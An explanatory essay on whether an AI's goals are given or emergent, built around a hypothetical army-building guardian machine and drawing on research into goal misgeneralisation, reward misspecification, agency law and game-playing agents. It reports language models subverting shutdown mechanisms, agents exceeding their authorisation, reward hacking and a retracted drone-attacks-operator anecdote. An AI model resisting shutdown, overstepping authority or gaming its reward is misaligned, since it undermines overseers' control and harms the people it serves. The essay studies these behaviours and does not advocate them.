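# Given or Emergent: How to Classify the Goal of a Machine That Builds an Army and Searches the Galaxy for Threats

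## The question and a running example

The guardian machine is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that builds an army and sends probes across the galaxy to look for threats. It illustrates a question from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. When a system pursues a goal, did people give it that goal, or did the goal arise some other way?

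"Given" and "emergent" are the usual words for the two answers. A given goal is one that an investigator can trace to what people instructed, rewarded or intended. An emergent goal is, roughly, one that nobody stated, though writers use the word in several senses. Knowing where a goal came from does not settle whether the machine pursues it for its own sake, so an investigator has to find out both. Even if we know who asked for an army, the machine might be building it as an end in itself or because an army helps with something else.

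### Five machines that look the same

Suppose observers on Earth can see only the foundries, the fleets and the probes. At least five different machines could produce what they see.

1. The ordered machine. A government told it to raise an army and look for threats, and it is doing so.
2. The protector. Its makers told it only to keep people safe. Nobody mentioned armies; the machine calculated that an army would help.
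3. The paperclip machine. Its owners wanted paperclips, a stock example in the field because the goal is so trivial. Anything that wrecks the factories reduces the supply of paperclips, so the machine defends the factories, and a defence with enough reach looks like an army.
4. The drilled machine. Its developers trained it in thousands of simulated wars, and in every one an enemy was on the way. It now builds armies where there is nothing to defend.
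5. The actor. This one is a language model, a system that learns from a vast quantity of text and produces more text (and, with the right tools attached, actions). War memoirs and space opera were in what it learned from. Something in its instructions resembled the opening of such a story, and it is playing the commander.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that when a goal isn't explicitly stated, observers have to infer it from what the actor does. The guardian machine's observers are in that position, and what they see fits all five descriptions.

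### Objective, reward, policy, training, deployment

Teaching a dog to fetch the newspaper illustrates each of these terms. The objective is the intended result, which here is the newspaper on the kitchen table. The reward is a score for what the learner does, which for the dog is a biscuit. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from such scores, the reward is a number. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a function R: S × A × S → ℝ, which takes the situation before an action, the action itself and the situation afterwards, and returns one number. The function can be very simple. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave a software agent +1 for reaching the right object in a maze and subtracted 0.1 for every other move.

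The policy is what the learner does in each situation it might meet. The dog's policy is to run down the path when the gate clicks, pick up the paper and bring it in. Training is the period in which the scores change the policy, here the two weeks in which the dog gets biscuits. Deployment is the use that follows, starting on the first morning the owner stays in bed.

The comparison fails in one respect that matters later. The dog eats the biscuit and enjoys it, but a trained machine-learning system need not pursue its reward, which is a signal that the training procedure uses to adjust the policy. Langosco and colleagues conclude that training a model on a reward R does not guarantee that the model will pursue R; it may instead pursue a proxy, something that went along with R during training. Suppose the newspaper always landed by the left-hand gatepost. The owner then cannot tell whether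 the dog has learned to fetch the newspaper or whatever lies by that gatepost, because both policies earn the same biscuits until somebody leaves a parcel there.

Language models go through more stages than the dog. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine the model, often by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. They then attach tools, release the product, and let users write goals for it in ordinary language. A military habit could therefore enter at several points, some of them long before anyone gives the model an order.

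The actor acquired its habit during pre-training. The report illustrates such learning with a model that has processed enough nineteenth-century romantic English poetry to produce new poems in the same style. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes that training texts also express a great diversity of human goals and values, and these presumably include the goals of generals. The example also assumes that a model that has learned to write like a commander would wage war like one.

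### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it serves another goal. Many authors say "terminal" instead of "final". *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives delicious food as an everyday example of a final goal and plastic as an example of an instrumental one, since people make plastic only because it is useful.

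The supplement also describes a coffee-fetching robot that gets out of the way of a truck. To do this, the robot only has to work out that it can't deliver coffee if it is crushed; it doesn't need to fear death. Another of the supplement's examples is closer to the guardian machine. A system whose only goal is to keep its reward button pushed has a use for factories, because they can make walls, robots and weapons to guard the button. The protector and the paperclip machine both follow this pattern, with people or paperclips in place of the button.

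An agent can have a use for something without pursuing it. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue them. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. The paperclip machine builds its army partly because the example gives it no other values that might stop it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly criticises scenarios of this kind, which tend to treat an intelligent agent as a single optimiser with one overriding goal.

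In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the opposing view, the orthogonality thesis, with some caveats. The thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very capable system could have almost any final goal, including a silly one. This makes the paperclip machine possible but not necessarily likely, and a running example only needs to be possible.

Training can also blur the distinction between a means and an end. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game, rewarding it for every chest it opened, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key worked well. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned it nothing and collecting them took extra time.

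*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a simple measure of this excess. The relevant test mazes had at most three chests within reach, so the agent, shown as a mouse, was probably giving too much priority to keys if it carried more than three. We might similarly suspect a guardian machine of giving too much priority to warships if it had far more than any threat could require, but we couldn't be sure, since cautious generals also build up larger forces than they need.

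### When the threat is gone

Now suppose the probes find one hostile fleet in the whole galaxy, and the army destroys it. From then on, the five machines should behave differently from one another.

| Machine | What it does next | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered machine | Follows the letter of its order, and stands down when its commanders say so | A new order, and tighter control over who may issue one |
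| Protector | Cuts the army to what the remaining danger to people seems to require; probably keeps the probes | A fuller statement of the goal, with limits on the means |
| Paperclip machine | Melts surplus warships down for wire; rearms if anything threatens production, its owners included | A different final goal |
| Drilled machine | Keeps building | Retraining that includes peace |
| Actor | Continues the story, perhaps with a victory parade and perhaps with a new enemy | A different role or prompt, and possibly different training |

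The predictions for the protector and the paperclip machine assume that, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says of well-functioning minds, instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful. To drop such a goal, the machine must also know that the goal is no longer useful. A search of the galaxy never quite proves that nothing is out there, so a protector that allows for undiscovered enemies could go on arming for a long time. From Earth, it would look much like the drilled machine.

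A small experiment illustrates the drilled machine. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world in which an agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. The agent could also collect shields, which earned no points, but when a monster ran into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield vanished. The agent should therefore favour shields while there are monsters about and apples once there are none. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then let it run for 200 steps. In the longer run it often destroyed every monster, but it went on collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples.

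The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The agent did not ignore apples, but it picked up fewer apples and more shields than an agent trained on full 200-step episodes. "Goal" here describes only behaviour, since Shah and colleagues do not require the agent to represent shields internally as something to pursue. Whether a trained network contains such an internal objective is a separate question. If the network also searches for actions that score well on that objective, it is called a mesa-objective.

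### Why the repairs differ

The problem was easy to fix in the grid world. An agent trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the agent trained on 200-step episodes. The obvious fix for the drilled machine is therefore to include some peaceful periods in its simulations.

However, that result concerns an agent that saw peace during its original training, and adding peace afterwards may be harder. Brown and Young trained 96 maze agents in two stages of 3 million steps each. Each agent learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, then an object of another. When later given choices between pairs of objects, the agents still showed preferences from the first stage, even for features that the second target lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and the agent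 learned less about the new one. By a loose analogy, peacetime training full of fleets and radar screens could reinforce the habit it was meant to remove. The agents were small networks in eight-by-eight mazes, so the results support little more than this analogy.

A new order is a much easier repair, and it suits a machine that takes orders, but an order to stand down might need careful drafting. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all of which now have successors), sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on how strongly and clearly they were told to allow shutdown. They obeyed this instruction less when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that usually come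 from a developer, than when it was in the user's message.

Scrapping the paperclip machine's fleet achieves very little if its owners leave its goal alone. The machine has the same reason to build another fleet, and it now has evidence that its owners are a threat to production. The protector is a milder case because its goal is roughly right, but it lacks any limit on how to pursue that goal.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that AI catastrophes arising from misaligned systems, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations and competitive deployment need not have the same causes or require the same safeguards. Harmful use may begin with a system that works exactly as intended, and the ordered machine could be such a system. Engineers who mistook it for the drilled machine would put it through months of peaceful simulations and might well make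 it a worse soldier, but the minister who gave the order would still be in office and free to give it again.

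## What it means for a goal to be given

The most direct way to give a machine a goal is to state it, as when a minister orders it to build an army. People can also give it a goal by rewarding it in training for pursuing that goal, or they can intend a goal without managing to express it in words or rewards. A goal may be given in one of these three senses but not in another.

### Instruction, reward and intention

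Suppose the ordered machine was instructed to raise an army and look for threats. In training, its developers had scored it on the number of threats it reported, because reports are easy to count. A probe now finds a convoy of unarmed mining ships, the machine reports a hostile fleet, and the foundries start building a new class of warship. The machine has followed its instruction literally, and its report would have scored well in training, but the minister wanted a quiet frontier. Whether people gave the machine its campaign against the miners depends on which of the three senses of "given" we mean.

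Nobody ordered the drilled machine to build an army. Its developers wanted it to build one only where there was an enemy, but their simulations rewarded it for building one every time. The protector's makers may never have thought about armies. It would be wrong to say they intended the machine to build one, and nearly as wrong to say they intended it not to.

It also matters whose intention we mean, since the minister, the developers and the company that runs the foundries may want different things. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, notes that training objectives may differ from deployment objectives, institutional objectives and what users intend. An investigator who concludes that people intended the army should specify which people intended it.

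People often leave more out of their instructions than they realize. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "triage these tickets", which states a goal but not which operations the software may perform, on what, or for how long. The model infers a chain of operations, which leaves a gap between what the user meant and what anyone can enforce. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about a related gap. If we cannot interrupt a machine once it has started, he wrote, we had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really desire.

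All three senses conflict in a military drone story that went viral in 2023. Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In the Society's conference report, which Willison (2023) quotes, a simulated drone was tasked with destroying surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had the final say on each strike. Training had "reinforced" destroying the missiles as the preferred option, so the drone treated the operator's refusals as interference with its mission and attacked the operator. The reward favoured destroying the missiles, the instruction at that moment was to leave them alone, and the Air Force presumably wanted them destroyed only when the operator agreed.

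No such simulation took place. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reported an Air Force spokesperson's denial, and on 2 June the Society added a correction to its own report. *Skynet*, a thread on a pilots' forum, reproduces the correction. In it, Hamilton admits that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He adds that the Air Force has never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome is plausible. The story is therefore no evidence of what a real drone would do. It also assumes that the drone adopted its training reward as its goal. Langosco and colleagues found with their maze agents that a trained system need not do this.

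### Meeting the letter of the objective

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Thorstad mentions an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The agent had learned what its reward favoured, so the fault lay in the reward, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the reward can be faultless.

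Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied such faults systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards, called proxies, for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, managing a patient's blood sugar and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy, then judged them by a "true" reward that represented what a designer would want. They sorted the flaws into three kinds, which the guardian machine could also have.

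| Flaw | In traffic | In the guardian machine | Proxies that lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Commuting time and acceleration (a cause of carbon emissions) both count, but acceleration counts too little | Safety and expense both count, but expense hardly at all, so the fleet is enormous | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed stands in for commuting time | Enemy ships destroyed stand in for people kept safe | 3 of 4 |
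| Wrong scope | The city monitors speed only on highways, and congestion moves to local streets | Only attacks on Earth count, so the machine lets the fighting move to the colonies | 1 of 1 |

Nine cases are too few to rank the three kinds, though it is mildly reassuring that most of the wrong weights did no harm.

In one of the traffic simulations, the software controlled a car trying to join a highway, and the reward was the average speed of the vehicles. Smaller neural networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway kept their speed and the average rose, but the people in the stopped car were stuck. Stopping the car had always earned a higher reward, but only the larger networks found that solution.

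Four of the nine proxies produced such a sudden change. Engineers therefore couldn't rule out that their reward favoured conquest just because their early guardian machines kept only a modest fleet. But more capable agents did not always do worse. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points in the game itself, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level.

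The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a grimmer example, which Thorstad quotes from the book *Human Compatible* (2019). People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because testing millions of compounds on everybody is the fastest way to find the cure. The request covered cancer but left out everything else that people care about. In another passage, which *Governing AI Agents* quotes, Russell warns that an AI system will often find a solution that pushes whatever its designers forgot to mention to an extreme value.

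Thorstad doubts that a very capable system would need to receive its goals in so crude a form. He gave the cancer task to GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best language model, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fair evidence that the model could work out what someone who asks for a cure wants, but weaker evidence of what an agent with laboratories and a deadline would do halfway through a long task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its instruction authorised. The cases come from forums and news reports as well as research, so they show that overstepping happens but not how often.

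### Does giving an end give the means?

Somebody might defend Russell's system by pointing out that people asked for the fastest cure and that the fastest cure required the trials. A defender of the protector could argue in the same way:

1. People gave the machine the end of keeping them safe.
2. The machine needs an army to achieve that end.
3. Therefore people gave it the army.

"Gave" must keep the same sense throughout the argument. If it refers to the words of the instruction, the first premise is true but the conclusion is false, because the instruction doesn't mention an army. If it refers to reward, the answer depends on what happened in training. Training reinforced army-building if armies led to safety and safety earned reward, though it also reinforced everything else that led to safety. It could not have reinforced army-building directly if no army ever appeared in training.

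Intention is harder still, because people often want an end without knowing what it requires. A couple may intend to have a view of the sea without intending to demolish the house opposite, and they may well give up the view once they learn that it requires the demolition.

The second premise depends on what "needs" means. An army is one way to keep people safe, but treaties, shelters or radio silence might be others. If one of these would be enough, the army is useful but not necessary. Whether it is necessary depends largely on how the instruction is worded. "Keep deaths from attack below deaths from traffic" leaves many ways to succeed. "Make people as safe as possible" requires every measure that reduces the danger at all, so the machine builds the shelters, signs the treaties and raises the army too. The phrase "as quickly as possible" has the same effect in Russell's example, because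 without it a slower cure that avoided the tumours would satisfy the instruction.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs a further premise, that whoever gives an end also gives everything necessary for it. In ordinary life this is false. Suppose you ask a friend to get you to the airport by noon, and by eleven the only way left is to steal a car. Stealing is now necessary for the end you gave, but you haven't asked for it, and your friend ought to check with you first.

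If necessity isn't enough to make a means given, neither is usefulness. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a study in which participants supervised an AI agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. By the researchers' count, the day's goals required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond them. In one of those 7, the agent read the user's bank activity to help budget for a trip. This might well have improved the budget, but the task didn't authorise it.

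### Implied authority

Lawyers have long dealt with a version of this question in the law of agency, where an agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute sets out the American rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency, and Open Casebook's *Agency* reprints the section on the scope of an agent's authority. An agent may do what the principal has stated or implied, and also "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives when deciding how to act. Authority for the unstated acts is called implied authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), citing Australian case law, similarly includes what is "reasonably incidental" to an express authority.

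The casebook illustrates the limits of implied authority with someone who has agreed to drive a package across the country. The driver may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console. Implied authority can still be quite broad. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites an American case about a remote chicken-processing plant, in which authority to recruit and hire workers also covered arranging their housing and transport.

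This rule permits some acts that the argument from ends to means does not, because an incidental act need not be necessary. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant whose employer wants an urgent document in another city by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had the authority to do this, since the employer stressed the urgency and set no price limit.

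In another way the rule is stricter, because an agent has authority for an act only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal has consented to it. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) discusses a similar delivery with a $100 limit, where an agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. The same would presumably hold if no courier charged less than $150, even though the delivery would then require spending beyond the agent's authority.

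If the protector were a human general, the answer would depend on who gave the instruction and in what circumstances. A defence ministry with an enemy at the border might well expect an army when it asks for people to be safe, but a town council worried about house fires would not. A principal who allows broad discretion may also have to accept reasonable acts that it later regrets, so the protector's makers couldn't always disown the army just because they never mentioned one. The paperclip factory's owners could expect a fence and a night watchman, but a war fleet is closer to the games console. The drone's operator had explicitly refused permission, so it couldn't be implied.

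Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), authority can also end when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If people authorised an army to fight one hostile fleet, that authority could end once the fleet is gone. Authority for a means therefore resembles an instrumental goal, which lasts only as long as it is useful. So an army can be both given and instrumental, since the protector may have its makers' permission to arm and still build an army only as a means to another goal.

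However, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* warns against equating software with a human agent. Software cannot consent to work for anyone, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't restrain it as it restrains a person. The legal test also relies on what a reasonable person would understand, which a machine may miss. In the article's hypothetical example, a user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and an AI agent buys a plane ticket to Japan to get them. A court could easily decide that the ticket was unauthorised, but only after the agent had bought it.

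For this reason, *Governing AI Agents* discusses systems that remain uncertain about what their principal wants and are therefore more likely to ask. The Restatement sometimes requires human agents to ask too. Frequent questions undo part of the benefit of delegating, but the protector would need to ask only once, before it built the first foundry, whether its makers wanted an army.

### Necessity and accident

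Fourie instead asks how a means arises from an end. The account relies on Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows according to its own nature, whereas a bed has a purpose only because people make and use it for sleeping. Fourie regards AI systems as complicated artefacts whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment.

Once people have imposed an end on an artefact, other things become necessary for achieving it. A bed, for example, has to be stable, roughly level and a sensible height. Aristotle calls this hypothetical necessity. Fourie argues that some instrumental goals arise in the same way. If training rewards long-range planning and the system then works where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary even though no designer asked for it.

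Other means and habits arise by accident, when separate chains of causes meet. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money and pays him back. For an AI system, these chains might be its training data, a user's request and a limit of the infrastructure it runs on.

The protector's army is hypothetically necessary if nothing else would keep people safe. The actor's army looks like an accident, since the people who collected the war memoirs and the people who wrote the instructions were different groups, and neither intended a military campaign. The drilled machine doesn't fit either description well. It needed armies in the simulated wars, and its habit of building them persisted in peacetime, when they were no longer necessary.

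Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as a normal feature of such systems rather than expect to remove them like bugs. One suggestion is to have a system plan over a shorter period, which would reduce its need to gather resources or preserve itself.

Fourie's account leaves several questions open. Fourie allows that different people may impose conflicting ends on one system, but offers no rule for which of them counts. The account also shifts too easily from necessary means to merely effective ones, and, as we have seen, the case for the army depends heavily on that difference. Hypothetical necessity can explain why an army follows from the aim of keeping people safe, but it does not establish that the people who set the aim agreed to the army, and Fourie is explicit that managing these goals does not mean accepting harmful behaviour. Finally, Fourie uses words such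 as "pursuit" only to describe how a system functions, so we cannot use the account to determine whether the machine has come to want the army for its own sake.

### The Zeroth Law

The robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction are a harder case, because they derive a new end from their instructions. Asimov set out three laws in a 1942 story, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* gives the text. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Decades later Asimov added a Zeroth Law, which the robots reach by reasoning from the original three. It ranks above them and forbids a robot to harm humanity or to let humanity come to harm. A 1950 story already implies this law, and the novel *Robots and Empire*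 (1985) states it outright.

Their reasoning makes some sense. The First Law forbids both injury and inaction, so a robot that can save a crowd only by injuring one person breaks the law whatever it does. It has to compare harms, and comparing the harms to many people could lead it to consider the harm to everyone. But the Zeroth Law goes further, because it protects humanity as a whole rather than any particular person. Since it outranks the First Law, a robot may now injure someone whom the First Law protects.

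The argument from ends to means is of little use here because protecting humanity may require sacrificing some people, so it is not a means of protecting each person. The law of agency gives a clearer answer, at least by analogy. An agent may interpret an unclear instruction, but placing its own rule above the principal's instructions is neither necessary nor incidental to carrying them out. People who issue rules that can conflict do leave the robot to rank them, but ranking existing rules does not require a new supreme one.

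Under the original three laws, a guardian machine could fight an alien fleet, because the laws protect only human beings, but it could not fire on human rebels. The Zeroth Law would let it fire on them if it calculated that they endangered humanity. An investigator could trace its war on the rebels back, one inference at a time, to laws that people wrote to prevent robots from hurting anyone. That might be enough to call the war given under the broad definition of a given goal. The war would also fit the rough definition of an emergent goal, since nobody had stated it as a goal.

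## What "emergent" can mean

The robots' war on the rebels was emergent in the sense that nobody stated it as a goal, but it may not have been emergent in other senses. A careful engineer could have predicted it from the wording of the laws, and the robots reasoned their way to it rather than picking it up in training.

Researchers also apply the word to different things. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) applies it to capabilities of large language models. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) applies it to strategies that software agents learned in a game of hide-and-seek. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) proposes treating goal-directedness itself as an emergent property of several agents interacting. A machine may be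 able to raise an army but have no tendency to do so, so evidence of emergent capabilities is not by itself evidence of emergent goals.

### Four senses

At least four senses matter for the guardian machine.

- An unstated goal is one that nobody put into an instruction or a reward. The protector's army is an example, because its makers mentioned only safety.
- An unpredicted goal is one that the designers did not expect. This depends on the designers as much as on the machine, and a goal that surprises one team may be old news to the next.
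- A learned goal is one that the machine acquired in training, as opposed to one that a programmer wrote in as a rule.
- A collective goal is one that a group has and no member has. Something similar is true of actions, since a crowd can surround a building but nobody in the crowd can.

A goal can be emergent in one of these senses but not the others. The goal of building a fence around a paperclip factory would be unstated, but people would predict it. If developers reward a chess program for taking pawns, it learns a goal that they both stated and expected. A programming error can have consequences that nobody predicted and that training did not produce.

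### Weak and strong emergence

In philosophy, emergence usually concerns how large-scale things depend on their parts. Mark Bedau calls a large-scale pattern weakly emergent if it follows entirely from what the parts do, but the only way to derive it is to simulate them step by step. A traffic jam that drifts backwards along a motorway while its cars move forwards is a plausible example. David Chalmers uses "weak" a little differently, for large-scale facts that are unexpected given the principles that govern the parts.

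In Chalmers's definition, a strongly emergent phenomenon arises from its parts, but even complete knowledge of those parts would not let us deduce it. He thinks consciousness is a clear case, and perhaps the only one.

None of the four senses requires strong emergence. A trained network is a long list of numbers with rules for combining them with an input. Anyone who copied the numbers and supplied the same inputs and random draws could, in principle, reproduce everything the guardian machine does, including its decision to build an army. This is compatible with calling its goal "unstated", which describes what people wrote down, "unpredicted", which describes what they expected, or "learned", which describes the machine's history. It is also compatible with "collective", because what each member does, together with the surroundings, determines what the group does. Someone who believes that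 only a conscious being can want a thing for its own sake might still appeal to strong emergence, but the definitions do not require that belief.

Weak emergence is closest to "unpredicted". If nobody can find out what a system will do without running it, it will probably surprise its designers now and then. But a system can also surprise them because they didn't think about it for long enough.

### Armies copied from people

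Three game-playing systems from 2019 are useful for testing these senses because their developers published the rewards. The systems differ in how much of their final behaviour those rewards specified.

AlphaStar, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, plays the science-fiction war game StarCraft II. A player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, raises troops, and loses when all their buildings are gone. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the game hides crucial information, which players have to discover by scouting. Any competent player therefore builds an army and searches for threats, as a guardian machine would on a larger scale.

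*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar's training. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, all by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone put it above 84% of human players. Copies of the system then played one another, scoring +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

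The researchers kept using human games in this second stage. They penalised an agent whenever its choices drifted from those of the version that had only imitated people. They also gave the main agents pseudo-rewards, extra scores for something other than winning. For one of these, they took a build order, the first 20 buildings and units that a player makes, from a human game. The agent scored better the closer its build order came to the human one. They measured this by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. Another pseudo-reward compared the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared over the whole game. They switched on each kind with a probability of 25%.

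The finished system ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its armies were emergent only in the sense that it learned to build them. No programmer wrote rules for raising an army, but the system learned from human games in which players raised them, and the pseudo-rewards encouraged it to do the same. The armies would not have surprised anyone who knew StarCraft. Much the same is probably true of scouting. Vinyals and colleagues mention it as part of the game rather than as something AlphaStar discovered, and it was presumably common in the human games.

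AlphaStar is also not evidence that rewarding a machine for winning is enough to produce an army. Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments on a single map, in which they removed the human data in steps. An agent trained with all of the data reached a rating of 1,540, while one trained with none reached 149, well below the 418 of the game's own "Very Easy" opponent. More training might have closed the gap, but at that scale the agent without human data hardly learned to play.

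Some of AlphaStar's strategies can more plausibly be called emergent. DeepMind found that agents in an earlier version first favoured risky early attacks, then dropped them for other strategies, such as building a stronger economy with extra workers. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who lost to this version 5–0, said it had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of before, so they were unpredicted, at least by him.

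However, DeepMind also gave agents in that version different objectives, which might include building more of a particular unit. Spectators who saw such an agent keep building one kind of ship could not have known whether it had learned that the ship was useful or was rewarded for building it.

### Rewards for the steps along the way

OpenAI Five, a system the AI company OpenAI built to play the video game Dota 2, learned without imitating human games. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy a structure in each other's base. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

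The researchers wanted the system to win, but a game lasts about 45 minutes and involves some 20,000 decisions, so a single score at the end is a poor guide to which decisions were good. So they added a shaped reward, which gives points for intermediate results that human players generally consider good. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists them all. Winning earned each hero 5 points, destroying a barracks earned 6, and each unit of gold earned 0.006. A hero that died lost 1 point.

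Killing an enemy hero had a score of −0.6. A kill also brought gold and experience, both of which earned points, and the researchers subtracted 0.6 because they thought the total was too high. Somebody who read only the −0.6 entry might wrongly think OpenAI had tried to discourage kills. To find out what people rewarded, an investigator has to add up all the points an action gains or loses.

The rewards also covered cooperation. If ρᵢ is what hero i earned by itself and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, the hero's final reward was

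rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ, which the researchers called team spirit, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the others earn nothing, so the average is 2. With τ = 0, the first hero keeps all 10. With τ = 0.5 it gets 6 and each of the others gets 1, and with τ = 1 everyone gets 2. At that last setting a hero gains as much from a teammate's success as from its own, so we shouldn't be astonished if it learns to help.

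The system therefore learned to gather gold, but people had stated that goal in the reward. It didn't learn to buy equipment. The researchers scripted each hero to buy items in a fixed order, which they varied somewhat in training, so any sensible choice of equipment came from the script.

Fighting as a group is a less clear case. Early in training, OpenAI Five tended to fight in large groups rather than save up resources. The reward had no entry for fighting together, but the entries for gold and buildings, and the sharing of rewards, could all have encouraged it. Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably influenced the style of play.

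They also trained a smaller version on nothing but wins and losses, which is better evidence. It needed much more training than the version with shaped rewards, but it learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently. It played the opening less well, but the researchers saw that it had learned to coordinate fights late in the game. So coordinated fighting can arise when winning is the only thing people reward. But the hand-coded opponent could beat only beginners, not amateurs, and the smaller version presumably still had the shopping list.

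### Forts that nobody asked for

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had the simplest rewards of the three. Baker and colleagues put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step the hiders scored +1 if all were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers scored the reverse. An agent that strayed too far from the play area lost 10 points. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they got no reward for doing so.

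At first the hiders just ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them to make forts. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use a ramp to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building anything.

The researchers had expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. This worked because the simulation let an agent move itself without touching the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building their fort.

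The forts were unstated and learned, but the researchers probably predicted them, since they had evidently foreseen an arms race that ran as far as the ramps. Riding on boxes was unstated, learned and unpredicted. It is also a good candidate for weak emergence in Bedau's sense, because it follows from the rules of the simulation, but the people who wrote those rules learned of it only by running hundreds of millions of games. Perhaps a programmer who was looking for such loopholes could have worked it out on paper.

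In another version of the game, the seekers earned points for eating food pellets and the hiders lost as many points as the seekers gained. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, which the researchers called completely surprising. Similarly, the protector's makers might expect it to build a shield around the Earth and find that the machine has confined every neighbouring species to its home planet.

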